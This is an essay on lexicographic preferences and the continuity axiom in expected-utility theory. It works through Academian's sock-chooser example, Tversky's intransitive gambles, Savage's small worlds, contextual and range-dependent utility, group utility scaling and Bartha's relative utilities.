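Let nuclear war have utility 0 and no extinction utility 1. The first two prospects tie only if asteroids have utility 0.002/0.302, or about 0.0066. The first and third tie only if asteroids have utility 0.001/0.891, or about 0.0011. No utility function can give asteroids both values, and the same conflict arises for every positive e.

This person gives up twice as much chance of survival to face a real mixture of the two dangers as to be nearly certain that any extinction would come from asteroids. She might be indifferent between a 90% chance of one catastrophe and a 90% chance of the other, as the parent is between her children. We could help find out whether she thinks one catastrophe is worse by asking her to compare a 30% chance of nuclear war and a 60% chance of asteroids with the reverse. Someone who prefers asteroids and satisfies the axioms would choose the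 first, while someone who only likes the uncertainty might not care.

In a footnote, Academian writes that it would be "a normative step backward" to count people who prefer uncertainty in itself as rational. This is too strict as a general rule. Stefánsson and Bradley describe a mountaineer who wants to avoid death and injury but finds a climb worthless without some risk of them, because facing danger is part of its value. She turns down climbs that are too dangerous, and an equally exciting simulation would not satisfy her. Her attitude is unusual but not obviously irrational.

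On the contextual reading, wedrifid's example cannot be just a tie-breaker, because the person gives up some chance of survival to get the mixture. One could count a nuclear war that happens when asteroids might have struck instead as a different outcome from a nuclear war that was the only danger. But on Broome's test, that difference has to give her a reason to prefer one to the other. A fair coin toss provides such a reason because it gives the losing child a chance, and a dangerous climb does because it calls for courage. It is much harder to say what the victims of a nuclear war would gain from having been at risk from asteroids too.

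## Whether the lesser preferences ever decide anything

The sock-chooser's taste for green socks matters only when her options tie on u₁, the utility that weighs immortality against death. Three commenters on Academian's post doubted that such ties happen often enough to care about. Matt Simpson wrote that secondary preferences "may as well not exist", because they affect behaviour only if two or more options tie exactly for best by the primary standard. Douglas Knight agreed, and added that someone who faces an apparent tie can usually measure the greater concern more closely. Liron imagined an agent that cares infinitely more about A than about B and receives a wrapped box with B inside. It would leave the box unopened, because it would do better to flap its arms in case the butterfly effect raised the chance of A by one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰).

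### How often options tie

A lottery over green socks, red socks and death depends on two numbers, the chance of green socks and the chance of death, so we can picture these lotteries as the points of a triangle. The lotteries that tie with a given one on u₁ have the same chance of death, and they lie on a line across the triangle. A line has no area (it has measure zero), so a lottery picked at random from the triangle has probability zero of landing on it. With more outcomes, the ties still have one dimension fewer than the whole set of lotteries, so they still have measure zero.

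Real choices aren't drawn at random from a triangle, and some models contain many ties. Chipman's investor, who first minimises the risk of ruin, may have a dozen investments that carry none. But the modeller assumed those risks were zero. A real investor can hardly rule out war or fraud, and will think some investments slightly safer than others.

Likewise, whatever makes her like one pair of socks better may also affect her safety. Drivers may notice red socks sooner at dusk, and if she thinks this lowers her risk of death by even one in a trillion, red has the higher u₁. Or green socks may cheer her up and make her a little more careful on the road. Then green has the higher u₁, and her preference is strong even in the context with death, but only because the socks help to keep her alive.

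Knight's point about measurement makes things worse for her. Suppose she is certain that one colour is safer than the other by one in a trillion, but has no idea which. The two pairs have the same expected u₁. But if she finds out which is safer, she can wear that pair, which lowers her expected risk by half of one in a trillion. She may lose a whole winter of pleasant mornings in green socks to the research, but those count only at the second level, so she should do the research unless it is itself dangerous.

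Liron's agent might avoid this problem. Flapping its arms could raise or lower the chance of A, and if the agent has no more reason to expect one effect than the other, the expected change is zero. But this works only if the two effects balance exactly, and even then the agent can look for a better-understood way to promote A before it turns to the box.

Academian replied with the example of an AI whose first priority is to make a certain light brighter and whose second is to make it redder. If the AI knew it could not make the light any brighter, its preference for redness would matter. Academian conceded that such situations are rare in the real world and that an imprecise reasoner would struggle to recognise one.

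### An argument for ordinary utility

Academian then used the objection to support ordinary VNM utility. If an agent who ranks options by u₁ and then u₂ almost never acts differently from one who uses u₁ alone, doubts about continuity are no reason to avoid the simpler theory. An agent can use u₁ and settle the rare ties however she likes, and anything she loses by doing so is unimportant relative to the context.

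This seems right as advice about which theory to use, but it weakens the case for the contextual reading. That reading was supposed to let the sock-chooser take the green pair every morning while refusing any risk of death for it, but she can rarely act on her taste for green if her options rarely tie.

People who pick socks by colour without a thought for their safety behave more like an agent with the single utility u₁ + 0.000001u₂. This agent's preferences satisfy continuity, and it accepts an added risk of death of up to about one in a million to have green instead of red. Both u₁ and the combined function are VNM utilities, but they can rank the same options differently. If the red pair is safer by one in a trillion, u₁ and the lexicographic ranking both put red first, while the combined utility puts green first. So u₁ can replace the lexicographic ranking almost without loss, but the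 combined utility better fits how most people choose their socks.

### When a small context can stand alone

Nobody's day is free of the risk of death, so it may seem that the sock-chooser can never consider a context that contains only socks. Independence lets her do so in one important case. Suppose she has a one-in-a-million chance of dying before she gets dressed, whichever pair she has chosen. Then her options are:

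| Choice | Expected u₁ | Expected u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Green socks | −0.000001 | 1.999998 |
| Red socks | −0.000001 | 0.999999 |

The shared risk cancels, so she takes the green pair, as she would without the risk. By independence, the same is true of any background both options share. It can contain death, immortality or anything else, and she doesn't have to know how good or bad it is.

This works only if the background is the same for both options. If the green pair is in another room and fetching it adds a risk of one in a trillion, the risks no longer cancel, and red has the higher expected u₁, which settles the choice. The agent with the combined utility can ignore the extra risk, because it lowers her expected utility by only about a millionth of what the green socks are worth to her. Small contexts are therefore safest for agents who satisfy continuity. The agents for whom the contextual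 reading was designed have to check that everything outside the small context is exactly the same for both options.

Savage faced a similar problem when he extended the theory to agents who supply their own probabilities. He thought that a person in principle has only one decision to make, how to live, but that in practice people isolate smaller decisions, which he described as taking place in "small worlds". *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)* (園, 2000), a Japanese commentary on Savage's use of the word "world", quotes his example of a man named Jones who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money.

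Each of these three outcomes is itself uncertain. The convertible is more fragile, which is worth putting up with only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm. If someone in his family falls ill, he will need the cash, and if prices rise steeply, he will be glad to have put it into a car. Savage concluded that an outcome in a small world is an act in the "grand world", with uncertain results. He called a small world a microcosm if it satisfies his axioms, its probabilities match those of the grand world, and the utility of each small-world outcome equals its expected utility in the grand world.

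Wearing green socks is also an act of this kind, since a day in green socks can end in many ways. The sock-chooser can consider her choice of socks in isolation only if every pair has the same expected u₁ over all the days that might follow.

Events outside a small world can also make expected utility the wrong rule inside it. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) points out that Savage's axioms show maximising expected utility to be rational when the agent models every uncertainty explicitly, which people rarely do. For example, a ticket that pays Jones a thousand dollars if his family falls ill is worth more to him than one that pays the same sum with the same probability on the spin of a wheel. An analysis that lists only prizes and probabilities treats the two tickets alike. *Bounded rationality and small worlds* (Grant and Quiggin, 2008)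 looks for conditions under which someone who gradually becomes aware of new possibilities can still rely on her limited picture. These conditions separate the propositions she is aware of from those she is not.

According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction between small and large worlds with two proverbs that Savage used. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are bridges that you cannot cross until you come to them. A context that includes immortality and human extinction is surely a large world, yet this is where a lexicographic agent needs her most exact comparisons.

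*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) treats small worlds as frameworks that people construct. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy between a decision and a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance, and the analogy may be good or bad. Leaving death out of a decision about socks is then a judgement that has to be defended, which is easy if very small differences in risk don't matter but hard if every difference does.

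### Treating small differences as noise

Another commenter, CronoDAS, suggested that the lesser preferences could decide more choices if an agent's estimates of u₁ are noisy. She then can't tell which of two nearly equal options is better, and may as well use u₂. Similarly, a hot cup of coffee in theory never quite reaches room temperature, but the difference soon becomes too small to distinguish from the thermometer's random fluctuations. Academian liked the idea but noted that the noise must be of a kind that more thought cannot remove, since otherwise the agent should think harder.

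Noise alone does not bring in the lesser preference. If her estimate of the difference in u₁ wobbles from moment to moment, it still favours one option at any given moment, and she could simply act on it. She needs a rule that tells her to disregard estimates below a certain size, and the obvious rule leads to trouble. Suppose she ignores any difference of less than 1 in the greater value and then goes by the smaller one:

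| Option | Greater value | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 |

A and B differ by only 0.6 in the greater value, so the lesser value decides and A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But C exceeds A by 1.2 in the greater value, which is too much to ignore, so C beats A.

A trader can exploit this cycle. Suppose she has C, and each swap reduces her greater value by 0.1. She swaps C for B, going from (1.2, 0) to (0.5, 1), because the loss of 0.7 is below her threshold. She swaps B for A for the same reason and reaches (−0.2, 2). She then swaps A for C, which brings her to (0.9, 0), because she gains 1.1 in greater value. She has C again, but with 0.3 less greater value than she started with. The person with circular tastes in sock colours could protect everything important to her by refusing to give up any of it for a swap, but this agent cannot,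 because she ignores losses below her threshold.

### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules of this kind and called them lexicographic semiorders, because they add one of Luce's thresholds to a lexicographic ranking. His example was an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. Given two applicants, the employer picks the one with the higher IQ score if the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise the one with more experience.

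Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tested whether people choose this way among five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by comparing the prizes, but between a and e by comparing the chances of winning.

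He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, each played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. For six of the eight students, the majority choices formed cycles, all in the direction Tversky had predicted. The violations were statistically significant by his test for five. In a separate session with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles. When Tversky doubled the steps between the chances of winning, which made them harder to overlook, only six did.

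One student explained afterwards that the difference between neighbours was small, so he chose the higher payoff, but the difference between a and e was big, so he chose the higher probability. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. Most of the students said that people's preferences are and should be transitive.

### What later analyses found

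Tversky had used the wrong distribution to test for significance. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober report in *Transitivity of Preferences* that when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the error in 1985, only one of the violations remained significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues also argue that a cycle in someone's majority choices does not prove that her preferences were ever cyclical. They imagine a professor who lets a student propose two meeting places and always picks the nearer one. On Mondays she teaches by the alumni centre, on Wednesdays by the library and on Fridays by the coffee shop. Over a term, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times out of three. But each day she ranks the three places by distance, so her preferences on that day cannot form a cycle.

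If a person always has some transitive ranking without ties, though not always the same one, then her chances of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The professor's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly at the limit. Someone who always followed the threshold rule would give 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Tversky's first student chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85%, so her total is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. That is over the limit of 1, but with 20 choices per pair it could easily be chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all such limits together, only one of the eight students broke them significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students in Illinois, without screening anyone out, and added a set of cash gambles with equal expected values and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Only one student broke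 the limits significantly, in both cash sets but not with the other prizes.

The question remains open. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications. It compared a threshold model with one in which people weigh all the differences, however small, but not in proportion to their size. People who weigh differences this way can also choose in cycles, for example if a gap of four steps in probability seems more than four times as large as a gap of one. For two-thirds of the participants about whom the models made predictions, a model that predicts cycles fitted best. For about a fifth of all participants, the weighing model did significantly better than the threshold model.

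Cycles can also arise in other ways. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of lotteries in which each is likely to pay more than the next and the last is likely to pay more than the first. Cycles could be the most common pattern of preference over these lotteries.

So some people probably do choose in cycles, though it is less clear that ignoring small differences is the reason. None of these experiments involved a concern that infinitely outweighed another, but they are relevant to CronoDAS's suggestion because they show how a sensible-looking way to deal with small differences can go wrong without the person noticing.

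Tversky did not think such a rule was necessarily irrational. It saves effort and usually gives nearly the right answer, unless someone has designed the options to exploit it. He also described how it can fail outside the laboratory. A man who means to buy the simplest model of a car for $2,089 agrees to power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each costs so little compared with the car. He ends up with a $2,593 car and realises he would rather have the simple one.

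### Rounding and imprecise probabilities

The sock-chooser can avoid cycles if she rounds each option's greater value before comparing options. If she rounds to the nearest whole number, A stays at 0 while B and C both become 1. She then ranks B first, C second and A last.

But rounding breaks independence. Suppose one option is worth (0.4, 2) and another is worth (0.6, 1). The greater values round to 0 and 1, so she prefers the second. Mixing each option half-and-half with an outcome worth (0, 0) gives mixtures worth (0.2, 1) and (0.3, 0.5). Both greater values now round to 0, so she compares the smaller values and prefers the mixture that contains the first option. Without independence, she can no longer assume that a shared background risk cancels, which was her reason for considering socks on their own.

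The rounding grid is also arbitrary. She ignores the difference between −0.4 and 0.4, but lets the difference between 0.499 and 0.501 override any number of lesser goods. If she rounds each day's options separately, she can give up 0.4 in greater value every day for a nicer pair of socks, which adds up to a loss of 146 in a year.

Perhaps her estimates are ranges rather than single numbers. Her evidence may be consistent with green socks being safer than red by one in a trillion, more dangerous by the same amount, or anything in between. If she prefers an option only when every estimate in this range favours it, the two pairs are incomparable on u₁ rather than tied, so u₂, which only breaks ties, doesn't decide between them.

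She could let u₂ decide whenever the estimates disagree, but this brings the cycle back. Suppose the greater values of A, B and C could each be up to 0.5 higher or lower than in the table. On greater value, A might then rank above or below B, and B above or below C, but C certainly ranks above A. She therefore prefers A to B and B to C because of u₂, but C to A because of the greater value.

Under a more cautious rule, she first discards every option that is certainly worse in greater value than some other option, and then picks the best of the rest by smaller value. Offered all three, she discards A and picks B, but offered only A and B, she picks A. This violates Sen's property α, which requires that an option chosen from a larger menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still includes it.

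### Choosing before a deadline

In Academian's most realistic case for the lesser preferences, someone is about to make a last-second bid in one of two eBay sock auctions that end at the same moment. If time runs out before she can tell which colour gives her the better chance of immortality, Academian thinks it would not be irrational to choose by colour.

Knight's objection doesn't apply here, because the deadline leaves the bidder no time to measure more closely. But the deadline alone doesn't make her options equal. Suppose she thinks one pair is safer by one in a trillion, and that it is equally likely to be the red pair or the green pair. Her expected u₁ is then exactly the same for both, and she can decide by u₂ without any threshold or rounding. But if she thinks red is even slightly more likely to be the safer pair, say 50.1% to 49.9%, then red is safer on average by two in a quadrillion,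 and she should bid on red.

An ideal reasoner would nearly always have some such leaning. A person with three seconds left to bid may have none, and then it seems reasonable to treat her ignorance as symmetrical and choose the green pair. This is the best case for the lesser preferences, but it doesn't explain why she decided to spend the evening shopping for socks on eBay. She had other ways to spend it, and it would be surprising if none of them had offered a slightly better chance of a long life.

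### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Liron's arm-flapping agent is an extreme case of a more general problem, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with trades like those in Yudkowsky's lifespan dilemma. A dying person starts with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance that the ticket works by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, that chance is less than one in 10²¹.

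In their terms, someone who takes every trade is reckless, and someone who refuses one, however many more years it offers, is timid. The only other possibility is to give up transitivity by holding that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. They prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

If we compare prospects by expected value, timidity means there is a limit to how valuable a payoff can be. Such a limit would get an ordinary VNM agent to open Liron's box. If nothing is worth more than 1 and the box is worth a millionth, then a one-in-a-googol chance of anything is worth far less than the box. The limit doesn't help the sock-chooser, because her u₁, which also never exceeds 1, gives the box no value.

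She could instead ignore very small probabilities. Academian admitted to feeling this way about the arm-flapping, and suggested that human brains may be too coarse to treat one in a googol as anything but zero. If she disregards every chance below one in a million, she can open the box. But in the devil's game she would accept 13,808 trades, leaving her just over a one-in-a-million chance of living, and then refuse the next one whatever the reward.

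A cut-off also breaks independence. She would refuse a two-in-a-million risk of death for green socks, but if she faces the same choice only with probability 1/4, the risk falls to one in two million and she ignores it. Her choices also depend on how she divides the possibilities. If a two-in-a-million risk of death consists of four equally likely kinds of accident, and she considers them one at a time, each is below the cut-off.

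A cut-off also doesn't always stop a great concern from dominating. The philosopher Petra Kosonen considers the objection that our chances of improving the far future are too small for us to give it priority. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen accepts that ignoring small probabilities protects us from "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and promises an incredible reward in return, but argues that the case for giving priority to the far future still holds.

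Some philosophers defend pursuing long shots. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, considers two arguments for "Fanaticism", which is nearly the same idea as recklessness. One is Hayden Wilkinson's, named after Indology, the study of India's past. In the other, Beckstead and Thomas point out that on timid theories, the best choice can depend on events in remote places and times that we cannot affect.

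This dependence limits what a small context can leave out, even for someone who satisfies every VNM axiom. Suppose a planner assigns N happy lives the bounded utility N/(N+1), and she can either save one life for certain or take a 60% chance of saving three. If no one else exists, the first option is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so she saves the one. If nine other people live happily in a distant galaxy whatever she does, the first option is worth 10/11, or about 0.909, and the second is worth 0.6 × 12/13 + 0.4 × 9/10, or about 0.914, so she takes the gamble.

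Independence lets her ignore a shared risk because, if the risk came about, the results of her choice would not. The nine people exist alongside those results, so she cannot ignore them in the same way, and she would have to know something about distant galaxies before deciding whom to save.

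## Other ways to make utility depend on the outcomes considered

If green, red and no socks have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the difference between green and red is half of the range from best to worst. Adding ice cream, at 50, reduces this share to a fiftieth. Adding death reduces it to zero for the sock-chooser, but only to about one in a million for someone who satisfies continuity and gives death a utility of −1,000,000.

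Under the contextual reading, it matters only whether the share is zero. Other theories use the share's size, so a preference gradually weakens as the range widens.

### Choosing with errors

People who face the same two lotteries twice often choose differently, even a few minutes apart. Economists usually describe this by supposing that a person chooses S over T with probability

P = H(λ[V(S) − V(T)]).

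Here V is a lottery's value, such as its expected utility, and λ is the person's precision. H is an increasing function that equals 1/2 at zero, such as H(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The closer the two lotteries' values are, the closer the probability of choosing either one is to 1/2.

In *Stochastically more risk averse*, Wilcox (2008) objects to this formula because utility has no natural unit. Suppose Bob's utility for £z is √z and Anne's is −1/z, which makes Anne more risk averse. Each chooses between £100 for certain and an even chance of £50 or £150. The utility of the certain £100 exceeds the gamble's expected utility by 0.34 for Bob and 0.0033 for Anne. If λ is 10 for both, Bob nevertheless takes the certain sum more often, 97% of the time against Anne's 51%. Multiplying Anne's utilities by a thousand would solve the problem in this case without changing her preferences, but Wilcox argues that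 any fixed rule for choosing the units will fail for some other set of prizes.

Wilcox's solution, contextual utility, divides the difference by the range of utilities in the pair:

P = H(λ[V(S) − V(T)] / [V(best) − V(worst)]),

where "best" and "worst" are the best and worst outcomes that either lottery can produce. The unit now cancels. Bob's advantage of 0.34 is 6.6% of his range, and Anne's 0.0033 is 25% of hers, so he takes the certain £100 66% of the time and she takes it 92% of the time. Wilcox took the idea from experiments on hearing, in which people confuse the same two tones more often when the whole set of tones they hear covers a wider range.

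To see how a wider range affects one person's choices, suppose her utility equals the number of pounds she wins and λ is again 10. She can have £60 for certain or an even chance of £100. The certain sum is better by 10 in expected utility and the range is 100, so she takes it 73% of the time. If the alternative is a 5% chance of £1,000, the certain sum is still better by 10, but the range is now 1,000 and she takes it only 52% of the time. If the alternative is a 1 in 20,000 chance of £1 million, she takes the certain sum 50.0025% of the time.

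However wide the range, she is never more likely to choose the worse option than the better one. The context therefore affects how reliably she acts on her ranking, but not the ranking itself. In this theory, she chooses almost at random when two options are nearly tied, whereas the sock-chooser picks the green pair every time despite the tie.

A lottery with a larger advantage can still be chosen less often than one with a smaller advantage if the range of outcomes is also larger. In an example of Wilcox's, lotteries C, D and E have expected values of 162, 160 and 150. D is better than E by 10 on a range of 300, and C is better than E by 12 on a range of 400. With λ at 10, D is chosen over E 58.3% of the time, but C, the best of the three, is chosen over E only 57.4% of the time. Wilcox also points out that raising the stakes, which experimenters often do to make people choose more carefully,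 may not make choices less noisy. If every prize becomes ten times as large, the range may grow as much as the differences do.

Wilcox tested the theory on data from a 1994 experiment by the economists John Hey and Chris Orme. Their 80 subjects chose between lotteries with prizes of £0, £10, £20 and £30. Each choice involved a set of three of these prizes, and the probabilities were the same for every set. Wilcox fitted four models of noise to the choices on two of the sets, £0–10–20 and £0–10–30, and used them to predict the choices on £10–20–30. This was a hard test, because subjects had taken the safer lottery 76% of the time on the first two sets but only 38% on the third.

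Contextual utility predicted significantly better than each of the three rival models, both with expected utility and with a theory that lets people weight probabilities unevenly. When Wilcox fitted the models to all three sets at once, it again predicted best, but its advantage over two of them was not convincingly significant. The gain was also modest. With expected utility, the contextual formula gave the choices people made a geometric mean probability of 56.2%, compared with 54.8% for the usual formula and 50% for guessing.

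The formula is less plausible outside the laboratory, because an outcome counts fully towards the range however improbable it is. Suppose both the £60 and the even chance of £100 come with the same one-in-a-billion chance of winning £1 million instead. The £60 option is still better by almost exactly 10, but the range is now a million, so the person who chose that option 73% of the time now chooses almost at random. Inferring the context from each comparison caused the same problem for the sock-chooser, whose preference between colours disappeared once both options carried the same tiny risk of death. An experimenter can avoid this by controlling which prizes appear on the card.

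Bias, as well as noise, can make choices depart from a fixed utility. In *The Domain and Interpretation of Utility Functions*, Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove (2001) compare a biased person to a pair of scales with arms of unequal length. Each object has a definite mass, but the scales can tip towards the lighter one. We can still test whether two objects have the same mass by replacing one with the other and seeing whether the balance changes. Similarly, someone might choose cleaner air over a video recorder but name a higher price for the recorder when asked about each separately. On this view, the utilities stay fixed, but the way the person treats the objects changes between the two tasks.

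Under this proposal, too, equal utility does not mean indifference, but the reason differs from that given by the contextual reading. A person can fail to be indifferent between two equally valuable objects because the comparison itself is biased towards one. The proposal needs an independent measure of this bias, since otherwise it could explain any choice, but it leaves open whether the bias can be measured from choices alone.

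### A new scale for each lottery

In Krzysztof Kontek and Michał Lewandowski's *Range-Dependent Utility* (2018), the utility of a sum of money depends on the lowest and highest sums that the lottery can pay, so this range can change how lotteries are ranked. The general theory allows a different utility function for every range. To make predictions, Kontek and Lewandowski use a special case with a single function D, which they call decision utility.

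Let l be a lottery's lowest prize and h its highest. We first rescale the prizes so that l becomes 0 and h becomes 1, then take the expected value of D, and finally convert the result back into money:

value = l + (h − l) × D⁻¹( sum of p(x) × D((x − l)/(h − l)) ).

The result is the certain sum that is as good as the lottery, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher sum. Among lotteries with the same lowest and highest prizes, this is ordinary expected utility.

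Allais's case shows what changes when the ranges differ. Take D(x) = 3x² − 2x³, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A certain $2,400 is worth $2,400. The lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing has a range from $0 to $2,500, and the formula values it at about $2,331, so the agent takes the certain sum. In the second pair, a 33% chance of $2,500 is worth about $962 and a 34% chance of $2,400 is worth about $940, so she takes the 33% chance of $2,500. Many people make this pair of choices, which violates independence.

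Theories that explain Allais's case usually assume that people give small probabilities too much weight. Here the probabilities keep their stated values, and the 1% chance of nothing matters because it extends the range down to zero. Lewandowski (2023), in *Self-presentation*, describes the aim as finding the smallest departure from full rationality that explains the best-known violations of expected utility.

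The departure is still considerable. With the same curve, an even chance of nothing or £100 is worth £50. Adding even the tiniest chance of £1,000 makes the range ten times as large and raises the value to about £70. The agent therefore prefers a certain £60 to the original lottery, but prefers any mixture of that lottery with £1,000 to the £60. She violates continuity in the same way as Lehmann's surgery patient. However, she does not give £1,000 absolute priority over £60, as the patient gives a long life over a few weeks. She values a one-in-a-thousand chance of £1,000, with nothing otherwise, at only about £18. She also violates independence, so no list of utilities in order of priority could represent her preferences.

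The jump at least goes in the right direction. With a curve that is steep at both ends and flat in the middle, such as D(x) = 1/2 + 4(x − 1/2)³, adding the tiny chance of £1,000 would lower the lottery's value from £50 to about £44.50, even though the change can only improve what the agent wins. Kontek and Lewandowski identify exactly which curves avoid such results. They conclude that the typical curve is S-shaped, and that both experimental data and the need to avoid such results support this.

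Similar jumps appear in the valuations of 237 economics students in Warsaw. The students stated the certain sum they considered as good as each of 67 lotteries over 0, 150 and 300 złoty, and then did the same for 0, 450 and 900 złoty. The average sums rose sharply as soon as the highest prize became possible and fell sharply as soon as the lowest did. A small chance of the middle prize, which leaves the range unchanged, caused no jump. Range-dependent utility was one of the two best-fitting models of the six fitted to these averages. The other assumes that people don't fully trust the probabilities they are told, so the jumps don't prove that the range is the cause.

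Because the range depends on the lottery and not on the menu, each lottery has a single value and the agent's choices are transitive. A near-tie means that two lotteries are worth nearly the same amount of money to her. Unlike a VNM tie, it may not survive when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one, because the mixture may have a new range. The utility of a small prize also falls quickly as the range widens. The curve gives £10 a utility of 0.028 on a range from £0 to £100, but about 0.0003 on a range from £0 to £1,000, so its utility falls almost a hundredfold when its share of the range falls tenfold. By contrast, the sock-chooser's second utility does not change when death is added to the context.

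### Giving everyone the same scale

The unit of utility also matters when a group adds up its members' utilities to make a decision, since anyone could dominate the decision by using a smaller unit to report larger numbers. One remedy is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst outcome on a list has utility 0 and their best has utility 1. Academian suggests instead fixing the mean and variance of each person's utilities over a set of outcomes.

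Academian interprets giving everyone the same utility scale as sharing power, not welfare. The shared scale limits how far any one member can sway the total. The utilities describe what members want the group to do, whether it is deciding how much holiday each member gets, which affects their own lives, or which charity will get its money, which may not.

Suppose Dora, Emil and Fay are choosing between a hospital and a school for a donation. Dora and Emil prefer the hospital and Fay prefers the school. With only two outcomes, everyone's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the hospital wins by two to one, as it would in a vote. Now someone adds a political party to the list. Dora and Emil dislike the party so much that the school is nine tenths of the way from it to the hospital, while Fay puts it halfway between her other two options:

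| Recipient | Dora | Emil | Fay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| School | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Political party | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The school now wins and the party comes last, although nobody has changed their mind about the hospital and the school. Equalising means and variances instead of ranges produces the same reversal. Each member's ranking is unaffected, since only the unit has changed, but the group's ranking depends on the list. If the list is the menu, the group violates Sen's property α. It could avoid this by using one long list for all its decisions, but it would then have to agree on what goes on the list, which affects how much say each member has.

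If someone's rescaled utilities for two options are nearly equal, she has little influence over the choice between them. If the party were bad enough to put the school at 0.999 for Dora and Emil, their preference for the hospital would have almost no weight against Fay's for the school. They might still care more deeply about the choice than Fay does, but the utilities would not measure this. If Dora and Emil would not accept any chance of the party, however small, to get the hospital instead of the school, the hospital and the school would both have utility 1 for them, and Fay alone would decide between the two.

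Rescaling also doesn't stop people from exaggerating within the range. If Dora and Emil claim to dislike the school as much as the party, the hospital wins again by two to one.

Academian has in mind a group that makes many decisions together, so that someone who uses up her influence on one has less for the others. This limit does not help much with a single decision. The researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a choice between a project that gives everyone on Earth one unit of utility and one that gives a randomly chosen person slightly over twelve billion units and takes one from everyone else. With a population of about six billion, the second project has the higher total. Academian replies that an agent can regard such a lopsided distribution of power as bad and assign it a low utility herself. She can then maximise her own expected utility without always favouring the highest total for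 the group.

### Comparing two outcomes from a third

The philosopher Paul Bartha uses ratios of utilities to describe preferences that violate continuity. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, writes U(A, B; Z) for the utility of A relative to B, measured from a base point Z that is no better than either. If the agent satisfies continuity, this is simply

U(A, B; Z) = [u(A) − u(Z)] / [u(B) − u(Z)],

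unless B is exactly as good as Z. If A is worse than B, a standard gamble between B and Z gives the ratio, which is the probability of B at which the gamble stops being worse than A and starts being better. If A is better than B, we find the ratio of B to A in this way and invert it.

This method also works without continuity. If every gamble that offers some chance of B is better than A, the ratio of A to B is 0 and the ratio of B to A is infinite. This doesn't require giving any outcome an infinite utility of its own, because an infinite ratio only describes which gambles the agent would accept. Bartha proves that order and independence are enough to determine all the ratios, and that the ratio for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the ratios for its prizes.

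Green socks are worth twice as much to the sock-chooser as red ones when measured from having no socks, and immortality is worth infinitely more than either. When measured from death, immortality is worth exactly twice as much as green socks, because socks lie halfway between death and immortality on u₁, and the ratio of green to red socks is exactly 1. Bartha calls two such outcomes relatively indifferent and points out that the agent may still strictly prefer one of them. Someone who satisfies continuity and gives death a utility of −1,000,000 would have a green-to-red ratio of about 1.000001.

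Moving the base point can therefore hide a preference but cannot reverse it. If an agent satisfies continuity, the move changes only the zero and the unit of her utility scale. A ratio close to 1 means an agent would accept only a small risk of Z to get the better outcome, and a ratio of exactly 1 means she would accept none.

Bartha developed the idea to repair Pascal's wager. If salvation has infinite utility, so does any chance of it, and tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is as good as believing. Bartha instead measures utility relative to salvation, with a worldly outcome as the base point, so salvation counts as 1 and every worldly outcome as 0. Believing is then worth q, the probability that God exists, and tossing the coin is worth only q/2. This scale gives all worldly lives the same value, but we can compare them by measuring them against a worldly life instead of salvation.

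This proposal is closer than the other three to the contextual reading, which Academian published three years later. Let O be the best outcome in a finite context, Z the worst and v the leading component. For every outcome X in the context,

U(X, O; Z) = [v(X) − v(Z)] / [v(O) − v(Z)].

The right-hand side is the context's VNM utility function on a scale from 0 to 1, so in such a context relative indifference is the same as VNM-indifference. But each of Bartha's ratios specifies the three outcomes it depends on, so "green is worth twice as much as red, measured from no socks" remains true when death joins the context. Enlarging the context can erase a strong preference, so a statement about strong preference may have to be withdrawn.

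Bartha also breaks ties among the best options by discarding any that are dominated, moving the base point up to the worst remaining outcome, and calculating again. Once death is no longer a possible outcome, having no socks becomes the base point, and the green pair ranks highest.

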